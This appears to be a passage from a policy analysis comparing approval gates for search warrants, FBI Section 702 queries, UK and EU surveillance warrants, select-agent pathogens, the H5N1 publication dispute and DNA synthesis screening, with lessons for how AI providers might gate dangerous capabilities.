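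### Three minutes in Utah

Utah's electronic system records, to the second, when a judge opens an affidavit and when the judge decides. These times give some evidence of how carefully judges read applications, which approval rates don't reveal. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained the times for 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

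| Outcome | Applications | Median review time |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2 min 50 s |
| Denied | 2,195 | 6 min 54 s |
| Retracted | 1,453 | 6 min 32 s |
| All | 33,465 | 3 min 3 s |

Judges approved more than 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. The 93% figure appears to leave out retractions. On first review, judges approved 27,637 applications and denied 1,902, and another 1,171 were retracted. The approval rate was therefore about 94% without the retractions and 90% with them. Most denials weren't final, since officers could correct the application and resubmit it.

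Judges decided about one application in ten within a minute. Drunk-driving cases, where officers want a blood sample before the alcohol disappears, explain little of this speed. Without those cases, the median approval took 3 minutes 11 seconds. Excluding resubmissions made almost no difference either.

The study concludes that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. The median affidavit had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. But much of that was template text and other routine material. The factual part had a median length of only 465 words, which an average reader could finish in two minutes, and judges probably read faster. So in a typical case the judge had time to read the facts, but little time to question them.

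Review time had almost no correlation with the length of the affidavit (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). This could mean that judges spent the same few minutes on an affidavit regardless of its length, but some judges left applications open for hours, which could hide a real relationship. When the researchers controlled for other factors, an extra 600 words was associated with about one more minute of review.

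The Utah courts dispute the study. They say in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) that they had warned the researchers about inaccurate data, and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. Both sides could be right if most reviews are short and a minority are long, because a few very long reviews raise an average but barely affect a median. The study's own average was about nine minutes after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases.

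Fast decisions aren't necessarily wrong, so the researchers also read a random sample of approved applications. Some were unconstitutionally vague, some relied on uncorroborated evidence and some contained important errors that the judge had missed. The researchers also found that some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve applications than colleagues in the same district, and there were signs that officers timed applications around shift changes to reach a preferred judge. If applicants can choose their reviewer, a gate is only about as strict as its most lenient reviewer.

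The Utah data cover only one state and end in early 2020. But in a 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings elsewhere in the country, the median proceeding lasted 2 minutes 12 seconds, so quick review predates electronic applications. According to a review of the Utah study in the online law journal Jotwell, other states probably have similar problems.

Even a judge who reads a warrant application carefully can miss a lie in it. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor during a raid on her home, although she wasn't a suspect. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, later investigations found that officers had lied under oath to get the warrant, and the judge had reportedly signed five warrants of this kind in twelve minutes. With more time, the judge might have noticed how thin the evidence was, but wouldn't necessarily have caught the false statements,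 having only the officers' account.

### Formality or filter?

A very high approval rate has two common explanations. Judges may approve almost anything, which would make review a formality, or officers may not apply when they expect a refusal.

Approval rates alone don't show how carefully judges check warrants. Suppose police in each of two counties consider 1,000 searches, 100 of which have too little evidence. In the first county, police expect a strict judge, so they drop 98 of the weak cases and submit 902. The judge refuses the remaining two weak ones. In the second, police submit all 1,000 to a judge who skims them and happens to refuse two of the weak ones. Both judges approve 99.8% of applications, but the first approves no unjustified searches and the second approves 98.

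For federal wiretaps, filtering by the agencies is a plausible explanation. A senior official has to approve each application, and the average federal wiretap in 2025 cost $98,716, so agencies have good reason to drop weak requests. But they only need to drop the ones they expect courts to reject. If judges accept general reasons why a wiretap is necessary, even perfect filtering would let through wiretaps that investigators could have done without.

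The Utah evidence is less favourable to the filter. Judges there do scrutinise at least some applications, since they deny some and spend more than twice as long on those as on the ones they approve. Officers also want quick approvals and gain little from a refusal. But applying online takes little effort, and refusals are usually temporary. The filter works only if officers believe that someone will notice a weak application, and the errors in the sample show that judges sometimes don't.

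Better evidence would have to include failed applications. Independent lawyers could read a random mix of approved, denied and retracted affidavits without knowing the outcomes, and estimate how many of each deserved approval. Nobody can do this in Utah at present, because the state doesn't systematically keep the denied and retracted ones. Agencies would also have to record the requests that supervisors stopped before they reached a judge. If there were hardly any, it would be hard to believe that supervisors screen out weak requests.

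Another test would be to see what happens when a court starts reviewing applications more strictly. If review had been a formality, refusals should jump, at least until officers adjust, but they should hardly change if officers had already been filtering out weak cases. Researchers could also compare warrant returns to see whether searches approved by quick judges find the named items less often than those approved by slow ones. They would need to assign applications to judges at random, because quick judges might otherwise receive easier cases.

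### What to look for in other gates

Six features of the warrant procedures could carry over to a gate on AI capabilities: specific facts, an independent decider, exhaustion of alternatives, expiry, a record and a remedy. For the hospital that wants an exploit, specific facts would include the address of the records server and the flaw that a scan had flagged there. A general statement that hospitals face cyberattacks would be like stock language in a wiretap application. The decider should gain nothing from saying yes, and the applicant shouldn't be able to choose who decides.

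The hospital would explain why a scan isn't enough, to show that it had exhausted the alternatives. To continue past the agreed dates, it would have to report its results so far. The provider would keep all requests, including those refused or withdrawn, so that an outsider could check its decisions.

The remedy for an unlawful search is the hardest feature of the warrant system for an AI provider to copy. A court can exclude the evidence, which takes away much of the search's benefit. An AI provider can close the hospital's account, but it can't take back an exploit the team already has.

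## Do necessity tests hold when officials already have the data or the tool?

A police officer with a search warrant still has to get into the house, but an FBI analyst who wants to read an American's emails may find them already on the bureau's servers, where a search takes seconds. An approved customer of an AI company likewise already has access to a capable model, with only rules limiting what to ask it for. Three legal regimes are meant to control each use of data or tools that officials already have: the American rules on searching foreign intelligence data, the British rules on interception and bulk data, and the EU rules on live facial recognition.

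### Searching what the FBI already holds

Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the news site anoni.net. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of targets, those relevant to its national security investigations, but its staff can search that data for an American's name, phone number or email address.

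The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes the rules for these searches. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts that make it reasonably likely the search will find some, and must choose terms that avoid pulling in other material unnecessarily. If a foreign spy's call records include an American's number, that could justify searching for the number, but not for everyone at the American's workplace.

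This standard has no necessity test. Wiretap applicants must explain why other methods won't work, but an FBI analyst only has to expect a useful result. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the FBI's procedures each year but doesn't see individual searches in advance.

### A standard that staff misunderstood

Audits by the Justice Department's National Security Division found few problems at first. From about 2016, they found a growing number of improper searches, many due to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. A batch tool made the problem worse by letting staff run many searches on a single justification, so one bad decision could affect thousands of people. In 2018, the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff carried them out, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It also objected that FBI staff, unlike those at the other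 agencies, didn't have to write down why they were searching for an American.

The FBI began requiring written reasons in 2019, but staff could pick one from a drop-down menu. Improper searches continued, including searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2021, the court questioned whether choosing from a menu amounted to a statement of facts. Some staff also found ways to read the results without giving any reason. The FBI closed that gap in September 2023 by requiring the reason before the search instead of after it.

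One part of the regime resembled a warrant requirement: from 2018, the FBI needed a court order before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crimes. By September 2023 it had never asked for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases that required it, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The staff who wanted the information had to recognise for themselves that they needed an order, and nothing in the system stopped them if they failed to.

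### Which changes reduced misuse?

The FBI changed its system several times between 2021 and 2024, and Congress wrote many of the changes into law in April 2024. Searches about Americans fell sharply.

| Year to November | Searches about Americans | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None (menu of reasons already in place) |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more; free-text reasons replace the menu |
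| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches about politicians and journalists; new training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers approve every batch; reasons required before the search; penalties for negligence |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyers approve every search about an American; auditors check every one |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No comparable change |

The new default probably had the largest effect on these totals. Until mid-2021, a search of the FBI's main systems included Section 702 data unless the user excluded it, so many people searched that data without meaning to. The FBI then changed the default to exclude it, and searches about Americans fell by 93% between the first and second halves of 2021. That figure exaggerates the effect, because nearly all the searches in the first half came from a few huge batches that one user ran to look for potential victims of a Russian cyber threat. Searches still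 fell by 86% between 2020 and 2022, a comparison that leaves out those batches, though other changes had also taken effect by then. An AI provider could similarly leave exploit-writing off, even in an approved account, until the user turns it on for a named job.

The share of audited searches that failed the FBI's standard is a better measure of whether staff justified their searches than the total number of searches. That share fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and to less than 1% in the year after April 2024. Most of the improvement therefore came before lawyers had to approve every search about an American. The inspector general thinks having staff write reasons in their own words helped, because it made them consider the standard and gave auditors something to check. But the inspector general didn't try to measure the effect of each change.

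These percentages are also rough. Before 2024, auditors sampled a few field offices over short periods. A single person could also distort the result. Between December 2023 and May 2024, 5.29% of searches broke a rule, but the rate would have been 1.61% without one analyst who had misunderstood the procedures.

The best evidence for prior approval comes from batch searches. Auditors traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batches run between 2019 and 2021. Since September 2023, a lawyer has had to approve every batch, and auditors have found only a few improper searches in them. The drop might at first have been because staff had almost stopped using the tool, but the errors didn't return when the number of searches run in batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025. Checking a batch is a good use of a lawyer's time, since one decision covers many people.

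Approval of individual searches has a narrower effect. In the first year after the 2024 law, FBI staff ran 9,089 searches they labelled as being about Americans, and auditors found that 127 broke some rule. Of these, 68 failed the basic standard. In 37 cases the user had mistyped a search term, and in 13 the user had left out a limit such as the type of case to search. A lawyer who approves a form can't prevent a typing mistake made afterwards. In the other 18 cases, or 0.2% of all the searches, the user didn't have enough facts to meet the standard, which is the kind of error a lawyer might catch.

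Logs and audits uncovered the problem and let the FBI find and retrain the people responsible. They may also deter carelessness. Staff talk about "FISA jail", although few people have been punished. By November 2024, the FBI had ruled on more than 800 cases under its 2023 disciplinary rules and found negligence in six. It referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct.

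Auditors could separate these effects by studying one medium-sized field office. Since June 2023, it has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including those about foreigners, for which other offices generally require neither. Auditors could compare its error rate on those searches with the rates at similar offices that have the same defaults and training. So far, the only evidence from this office is about workload, which its staff say the lawyers can manage.

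The controls may also be stopping legitimate searches. Several officials told the inspector general that staff might be missing threats because of the paperwork, the repeated audits and the fear of discipline, though none of the interviewees who run searches said they were reluctant to do so. The Justice Department also gave the oversight board's staff anecdotal evidence that some FBI employees read the data by hand instead of searching it. If so, the controls may be leading them to use a slower method that exposes more private conversations and leaves auditors less to check.

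### What the compliance figures leave out

The inspector general's data give a compliance rate of 98.6% for searches about Americans, and the government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) puts it at 98.9%. Both figures cover only searches the FBI recorded and labelled as being about an American.

In August 2024, the National Security Division learned that the FBI's main system had a filter that let users pick one person from a list of everyone in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The division concluded that each use counted as a search under the rules, but users hadn't been required to give a reason or get approval, and the system hadn't recorded each use. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with the proper controls. Nobody knows how many searches users ran with it. In CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't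 explain*, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours a warrant requirement, says these were clearly searches that the FBI chose not to count. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, replies that most would probably have complied, because each one narrowed a search that was already permitted, but he concedes that no data exist to confirm this.

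Labelling causes a similar problem. Auditors sampled about 11,000 searches that staff had marked as being about foreigners and found 66 (0.6%) that were really about Americans. Most of the 66 were run without the required approval, and one employee following outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of them. The audit of every search about an American misses these because it covers only searches labelled that way. The auditors also have no direct access to the FBI's systems, so they depend on the FBI for logs. An AI provider is better placed because it runs the model and can record what customers do without relying on their account.

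The compliance rates also don't measure whether a search was necessary. The closest thing to a necessity test was the personal practice of Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, who had to approve searches about politicians and journalists. Abbate told the inspector general that he asked whether less intrusive options were available and that he refused several requests, sometimes because there were. Another witness remembered two or three refusals. The FBI couldn't supply examples because it records only the requests it approves. The inspector general recommended recording refused requests too, which could be done in a spreadsheet, but the FBI declined, saying this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. Searches in the sensitive categories, which also include religious organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributes the rise to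 operational need and greater familiarity with the rules, but without records of refusals it is hard to tell whether approval has become easier to get.

### The dispute over a warrant

Many civil liberties groups want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches already collected messages for an American's communications. They argue that the government obtained the messages without a warrant only because it was targeting someone else, and that searching them for an American is a new intrusion. Brookings reports that a federal appeals court gave this argument some support in 2019, as did a trial judge in the same case in December 2024, but the surveillance court has rejected it.

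The intelligence agencies reply that warrants would slow urgent investigations. The FBI might also lack probable cause to search for victims, such as a company that Russian hackers are trying to break into, because they have done nothing wrong. Congress could make exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent, which would leave the dispute mainly about suspects.

How much a warrant requirement would add depends partly on whether the recent improvement lasts. In a June fact sheet, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) maintains that earlier reforms did little to address the risks. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fall in errors, but the reforms are mostly internal, and the executive branch can weaken them. In 2025 the FBI moved its chronically understaffed audit office into another division and removed the office's senior post. The legal duty to audit every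 search about an American was due to end in April 2026, although the inspector general urged the Justice Department to continue the audits. A requirement for a judge's approval would be harder to remove quietly. However, the crime-evidence searches suggest that requiring a court order protects people only if the system blocks the search until somebody enters one.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. In April, the House had passed a three-year renewal with new oversight but no warrant requirement, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but the Senate didn't take it up. A later compromise collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence, according to Michigan Public (2026). Collection continues because the surveillance court reportedly approved another year of it in March. The Congressional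 Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders, and the rules attached to them, remain in force until they run out.

The Brennan Center calculates that this will happen on March 17, 2027. The agencies would then generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. As of November 18, Congress hadn't decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) thinks the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme, which gives both sides a reason to care about the timing.

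### Britain's two approvals

British law already requires something close to what the American campaigners want. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, intelligence agencies may intercept overseas communications in bulk. But to read the content of messages by searching for a person known to be in the British Islands, they need a separate warrant for that person.

Such a warrant goes through the same two approvals as one for tapping a phone. A government minister must conclude that it is necessary for a purpose such as national security or preventing serious crime, and that the intrusion is proportionate to the aim. The minister must also consider whether less intrusive means could reasonably produce the information. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, then reviews those conclusions. In an emergency, the agency can start with only the minister's approval, but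 a commissioner must review it within three working days and can order the agency to destroy what it has collected. An ordinary warrant lasts six months, compared with 30 days for an American wiretap order.

Courts across Europe apply a "necessary and proportionate" test when a government interferes with a right. They ask whether the measure can achieve its aim (suitability), whether a less intrusive measure would do as well (necessity), and whether the gain is worth the intrusion (balance). Suppose police want to scan every face in a railway station to find a kidnapped child. The scan is suitable only if they have a usable photograph and some reason to think the child will pass through. It is unnecessary if staff watching two exits would be just as likely to find the child. If no less intrusive measure would work as well, the court weighs the chance of a rescue against the intrusion on thousands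 of passengers.

In terms of the approval rule, suitability means that a use has some benefit, necessity depends only on the extra benefit over a safer alternative, and balance depends on how that extra benefit compares with the harm. The FBI's standard mostly tests suitability, so even perfect compliance with it wouldn't establish necessity or balance.

The balance step can be lenient. In 2020, the English Court of Appeal considered a challenge by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The court accepted that the scans were proportionate because the effect on each passer-by was slight. It still found them unlawful, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, a problem similar to a lack of particularity.

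British commissioners have refused few of the warrants that reach them, but as with American wiretaps, that alone doesn't show how carefully they check. They see the applications in full and can ask for more information before deciding. They apply the principles of judicial review, which normally means checking whether a decision was lawful rather than remaking it. Critics of the Act feared that commissioners would therefore only catch irrational decisions, but 2018 guidance from the commissioners' office rejected such a narrow approach where privacy rights are at stake.

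The errors agencies report are often mundane. British oversight reports have described police arresting innocent people or searching their homes because somebody mistyped an internet address or misread a time zone. As with the FBI's misspelt searches, the mistake may have come after a sound approval.

A more serious failure involved MI5, the domestic security service. In January 2023, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5 had broken the law between late 2014 and April 2019 by keeping intercepted data without proper controls on reviewing and deleting it. MI5 had failed to report the problem promptly, and ministers kept approving warrants without making adequate enquiries. The judicial commissioners, who began approving warrants during this period, relied on the same false assurances that MI5 was handling the data properly, so their approval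 added little protection.

### Live facial recognition in the European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies this approach to an AI capability, so police may be allowed to use the same software for some searches but not others. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition, and other remote biometric identification, in public places, except where strictly necessary for one of three listed aims. The aims are to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism; and to find suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

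Before using the system, police must assess its effect on fundamental rights, register it in an EU database, and get approval from a court or an independent authority whose decision binds them. The approval must limit when and where police use the system and whom they look for. The court or authority must weigh the harm of not using the system against the consequences for everyone it affects, and needs objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate. In an urgent case, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results, but they may already have arrested someone.

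The exceptions apply only in countries that pass their own law permitting them, and a country may permit fewer uses than the Act allows, or none. Police must also report every use to two national regulators, which send annual figures to the European Commission. These reports should eventually provide better evidence than the FBI's records, provided police recognise each use as one the Act covers.

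Hungary has tested that condition. In March 2025, its parliament made it easier to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attend a banned event. European digital rights groups argued that this violated Article 5, because attending a banned march is a minor offence, not one of the serious crimes the Act lists. The dispute is partly over whether the Hungarian system counts as live, since police submit still images for matching. The Act treats matching after a short delay as live, to prevent evasion, but applies looser rules to searches of older recordings. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest that June despite a ban, and police announced afterwards that they wouldn't penalise those who took part.

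Penalties may be weakest against the users whom Article 5 is meant to restrain. A company that breaches the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether public authorities, including the police, can be fined.

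## How is access to dangerous pathogens and findings about them controlled?

Unlike the officials who apply for warrants, most people who want to work with dangerous pathogens are scientists at universities, companies and public laboratories, so they are more like the customers of an AI provider. They may need a vial of bacteria, the details of somebody else's experiment or custom-made DNA, and the United States controls each of these differently.

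### Registered laboratories and vetted staff

In 1995, an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris used the letterhead of a nonexistent laboratory to buy plague bacteria by mail from a collection that supplies microbes to scientists. No law barred him from owning the bacteria, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of the most dangerous agents, and after the anthrax attacks of 2001 it extended the rules to possession and use.

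The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service run the Select Agent Program, which controls access to a published list of microbes and toxins. An institution that wants to hold one must register and list the agents, where it will keep them, the work it plans and who will have access. The FBI checks each person's records for anything Congress has made disqualifying, such as a serious criminal conviction. An approval lasts at most three years, and federal inspectors visit the laboratories.

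The law also requires a legitimate need to handle the agent. The government vets each person but leaves most of the judgement about need to the institution that employs them. Federal officials approve particular uses in advance only for a short list of restricted experiments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity has enforceable penalties beyond those in this programme.

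According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, published in September 2025, the program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with active FBI checks. The government denied access to 18 people that year. If about a third of approvals come up for renewal each year, the refusal rate would be roughly 0.6%. As with wiretaps, a low rate could mean either that the checks are lax or that people who would fail rarely apply. The second explanation is more plausible here, because the disqualifying criteria are public and people who know they would fail have little reason to apply.

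Federal Select Agent Program inspectors made 196 visits in 2024. No institution had its registration suspended or revoked, though two were working through corrective plans, and officials referred 14 security matters to the FBI. Institutions reported no thefts and nine losses. One missing sample was found, and the other eight cases proved to be record-keeping errors. There were 273 reports of releases, none of which caused illness or spread outside a laboratory. In 2025, the program issued 88% of its 164 final inspection reports within its target of 30 business days.

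Many of these reassuring figures depend on what institutions notice and report. In 2015, the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had accidentally sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over about 12 years. The staff thought they had killed the bacteria, so they didn't treat the shipments as transfers of a listed agent. In much the same way, the FBI searches escaped their controls when staff mislabelled them as being about foreigners.

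### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist, who sued the government and received a settlement worth about $5.8 million. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

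Some scientists and former colleagues doubt that Ivins did it. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in his charge, partly through genetic evidence. A National Research Council committee, which reviewed the science at the FBI's request, concluded in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from the flask but wasn't enough on its own to establish this. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found weaknesses in how the FBI validated its genetic tests and used statistics.

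If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, he had a job that required anthrax, the skill to handle it and his employer's approval. The FBI's checks on laboratory staff didn't exist in 2001, but he evidently passed them later, since he kept his access until late 2007. A panel of mostly psychiatric experts later studied his medical records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. A fuller assessment might therefore have excluded him, although a search for criminal convictions would not have.

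Asking Ivins about his purpose wouldn't have helped much either, because he had a legitimate one, but closer monitoring might have. Investigators later pointed to entry records showing that he had spent an unusual number of nights alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings. He gave innocent explanations for those nights, but nobody had asked him about them at the time. If the FBI was wrong to blame Ivins, the case is weaker evidence about vetting, though the spores belonged to a laboratory strain and the sender probably had access to a laboratory or help from someone who did.

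In 2010, an executive order created a top tier for the select agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Institutions that hold these agents must now assess whether staff are suitable and keep watching for warning signs. The order (text on CustomsMobile) also records a concern that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research.

Some evidence already supported that concern. Dias and colleagues estimated in *PNAS* in 2010 that, after the new laws, research on listed agents produced between a fifth and a half as many papers per million dollars as before. The surge in funding after 2001 may explain some of that decline, but the estimate suggests that a gate can make honest users' work much less productive even when it refuses very few of them.

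### The bird flu papers

Findings about a pathogen are harder to contain than a select agent stored in a freezer, where inspectors can look for it. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers describing altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. This was gain-of-function research, which the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines broadly to cover any mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability.

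The US government had helped to pay for the work. In December 2011, its expert advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board's plan depended on having a separate way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The editor of *Science* said the journal's cooperation would depend heavily on the government setting up such a system.

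Nobody built a system for sharing the details only with people who qualified. Officials first had to decide who those people were. Health laboratories in countries where the virus was circulating could argue that they needed the details to recognise dangerous strains, and vaccine developers and other flu researchers could also argue that they needed them. A list that served all these groups would have included hundreds of people in dozens of countries, and the US government had no way to vet many of them.

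It was also unclear who should decide which researchers got access. The United States had funded the research, but Fouchier's laboratory was Dutch, and flu research relies on countries sharing their virus samples. If an American official had refused access to an Indonesian laboratory, Indonesia might have become less willing to share its samples. The World Health Organization seemed a more neutral choice, but it had no system for vetting applicants or punishing leaks. At a meeting it held in February 2012, a group of mostly flu experts concluded that controlled access couldn't be set up quickly, and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

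Many people doubted that the secret would last. Fouchier had already discussed the results at a conference, and editors, reviewers and officials had read the manuscripts. Each new recipient would have made a leak more likely, and a single leak would have been enough to end the secrecy.

Export law made sharing even harder. American export controls generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish, so withholding the details could have removed the exemption and made a government licence necessary to share them with foreign scientists. The Dutch government treated publication as a possible export, and Fouchier applied for a licence under protest. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether publishing such research requires an export licence.

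The advisory board reconsidered in March 2012, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The missing scheme was one reason. Another was that the revised papers made clear that the ferrets infected through the air hadn't died, which lowered the estimate of harm. Officials also told the board that the findings could help with surveillance, which raised the estimate of benefit. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce that result. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

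The board had tried to apply use gating to information after the research was finished, with only months to act and no custodian or agreed list of users. The dispute therefore shows how much a gatekeeper has to settle before the first request arrives, but it doesn't prove that controlled sharing is impossible.

### Deciding before the experiment

American policy has since focused on the earlier decision of whether to fund an experiment at all. Under 2017 guidance, the health department had to review certain projects that could create a potential pandemic pathogen. To pass, a project had to be necessary, meaning that no feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question at less risk. The department reviewed only a handful of projects, and the first two it approved came from the Kawaoka and Fouchier laboratories. The public learned of these approvals in 2019 from a report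 in *Science*, not an official announcement.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, replaces that guidance and several other policies. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one focuses on the potential consequences of the research.

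Scientists applying for federal money must state in writing whether their project falls, or might fall, into the banned category. If it might, they and a committee at their institution weigh its risks and benefits and write a plan to keep it out of the category, including changes to the experiments. A single national review body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days if possible. If approved work later seems to have entered the banned category, the scientists must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

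This is use gating with an independent reviewer. The scientist's answer is the first step in deciding which projects need review, and the institution must attest that the answer is correct. The funding agency then checks the answers for every proposal it is considering and identifies risky projects that the scientist and the institution missed. The review body is also allowed to audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year to look for further errors. An institution found in violation can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

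The policy treats benefits inconsistently. Its opening section describes research that shouldn't take place "in any circumstance", which suggests an absolute ban. But a footnote to the definition says that reviewers should weigh potential medical benefits against the potential harm, so those benefits could help keep a project out of the banned category. The policy has no necessity test as explicit as the one from 2017, though the changes it requires to experiments push applicants towards safer methods.

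Even some scientists who favour tighter rules worry about vague wording, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that one part of the policy requires review committees only at institutions with potentially dangerous projects, while another seems to require them at any institution with federal life sciences funding. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports a more basic objection from infectious disease experts, who say that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

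The policy is too new to judge by its results. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees, and federal funding for potentially dangerous projects remains suspended until the agencies issue guidance and the review system exists. The ban does not cover privately funded research, although institutions that also receive federal life sciences money must report such work each year. Purely computational research is mostly exempt.

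The policy requires little on publication, the issue that started the bird flu dispute. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. A project's plan can include warning publishers before submission, but the policy gives other scientists no way to apply for details the authors withhold. Officials would have to improvise again if a dangerous result emerged from research nobody had expected to be dangerous.

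### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check a request before shipping anything. In 2002, scientists reported building poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, and private companies began taking steps to prevent misuse (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2010, the federal government issued voluntary guidance for providers to screen both the sequence and the customer.

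Software first compares the order with sequences of concern, meaning those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, the provider checks the customer, and might confirm that the customer's institution exists, that the customer works there and that the work has safety approval. Only this second step could distinguish a university virologist from a person with a false company name who orders the same viral gene. The health department's guidance, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, extends the check to each recipient of such a sequence, so that a reseller or colleague can't pass it on to someone who hasn't been checked.

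Edward You, a former FBI agent who worked on the 2010 guidance, writes in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the guidance had to address both what people were ordering and what they intended to do with it. The experts built lists and screening tools for the first question. He admits that they did much less on the second, which required understanding human behaviour.

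In 2023, MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested the whole process with the FBI's approval. They sent 38 providers disguised orders for fragments of a historical pandemic virus. Thirty-six shipped the fragments, one refused, and one asked for evidence of safety approval.

That is a false-approval rate of about 95%. Even if these providers served every honest customer, a harmful order would be nearly as likely to succeed as a legitimate one, so the gate would hardly lower q in the approval rule. The result is limited because the fragments were legal to sell and harmless on their own, the researchers knew more about screening than most criminals would, and the test predates the current federal rules. But it shows that the two checks aren't independent. If a provider examines the customer closely only after the software finds a match, an order that the software misses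 also avoids the closer customer check.

A team led by Microsoft scientists tested screening software alone in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. The team used AI to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer and ran them through four screening programs, some of which missed many of the designs. After developers updated the software, it caught on average about 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work.

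This was an improvement, and it came from the testers and developers working together before publication. It can't be compared directly with the MIT result, because no company received an order and no customer had to explain anything. Nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous, because the team didn't make any of the proteins. The team protected the sensitive data by having a biosecurity organisation release them only to applicants who give their identity, affiliation and intended use. Nobody managed to set up a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers.

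### From voluntary screening to a mandate

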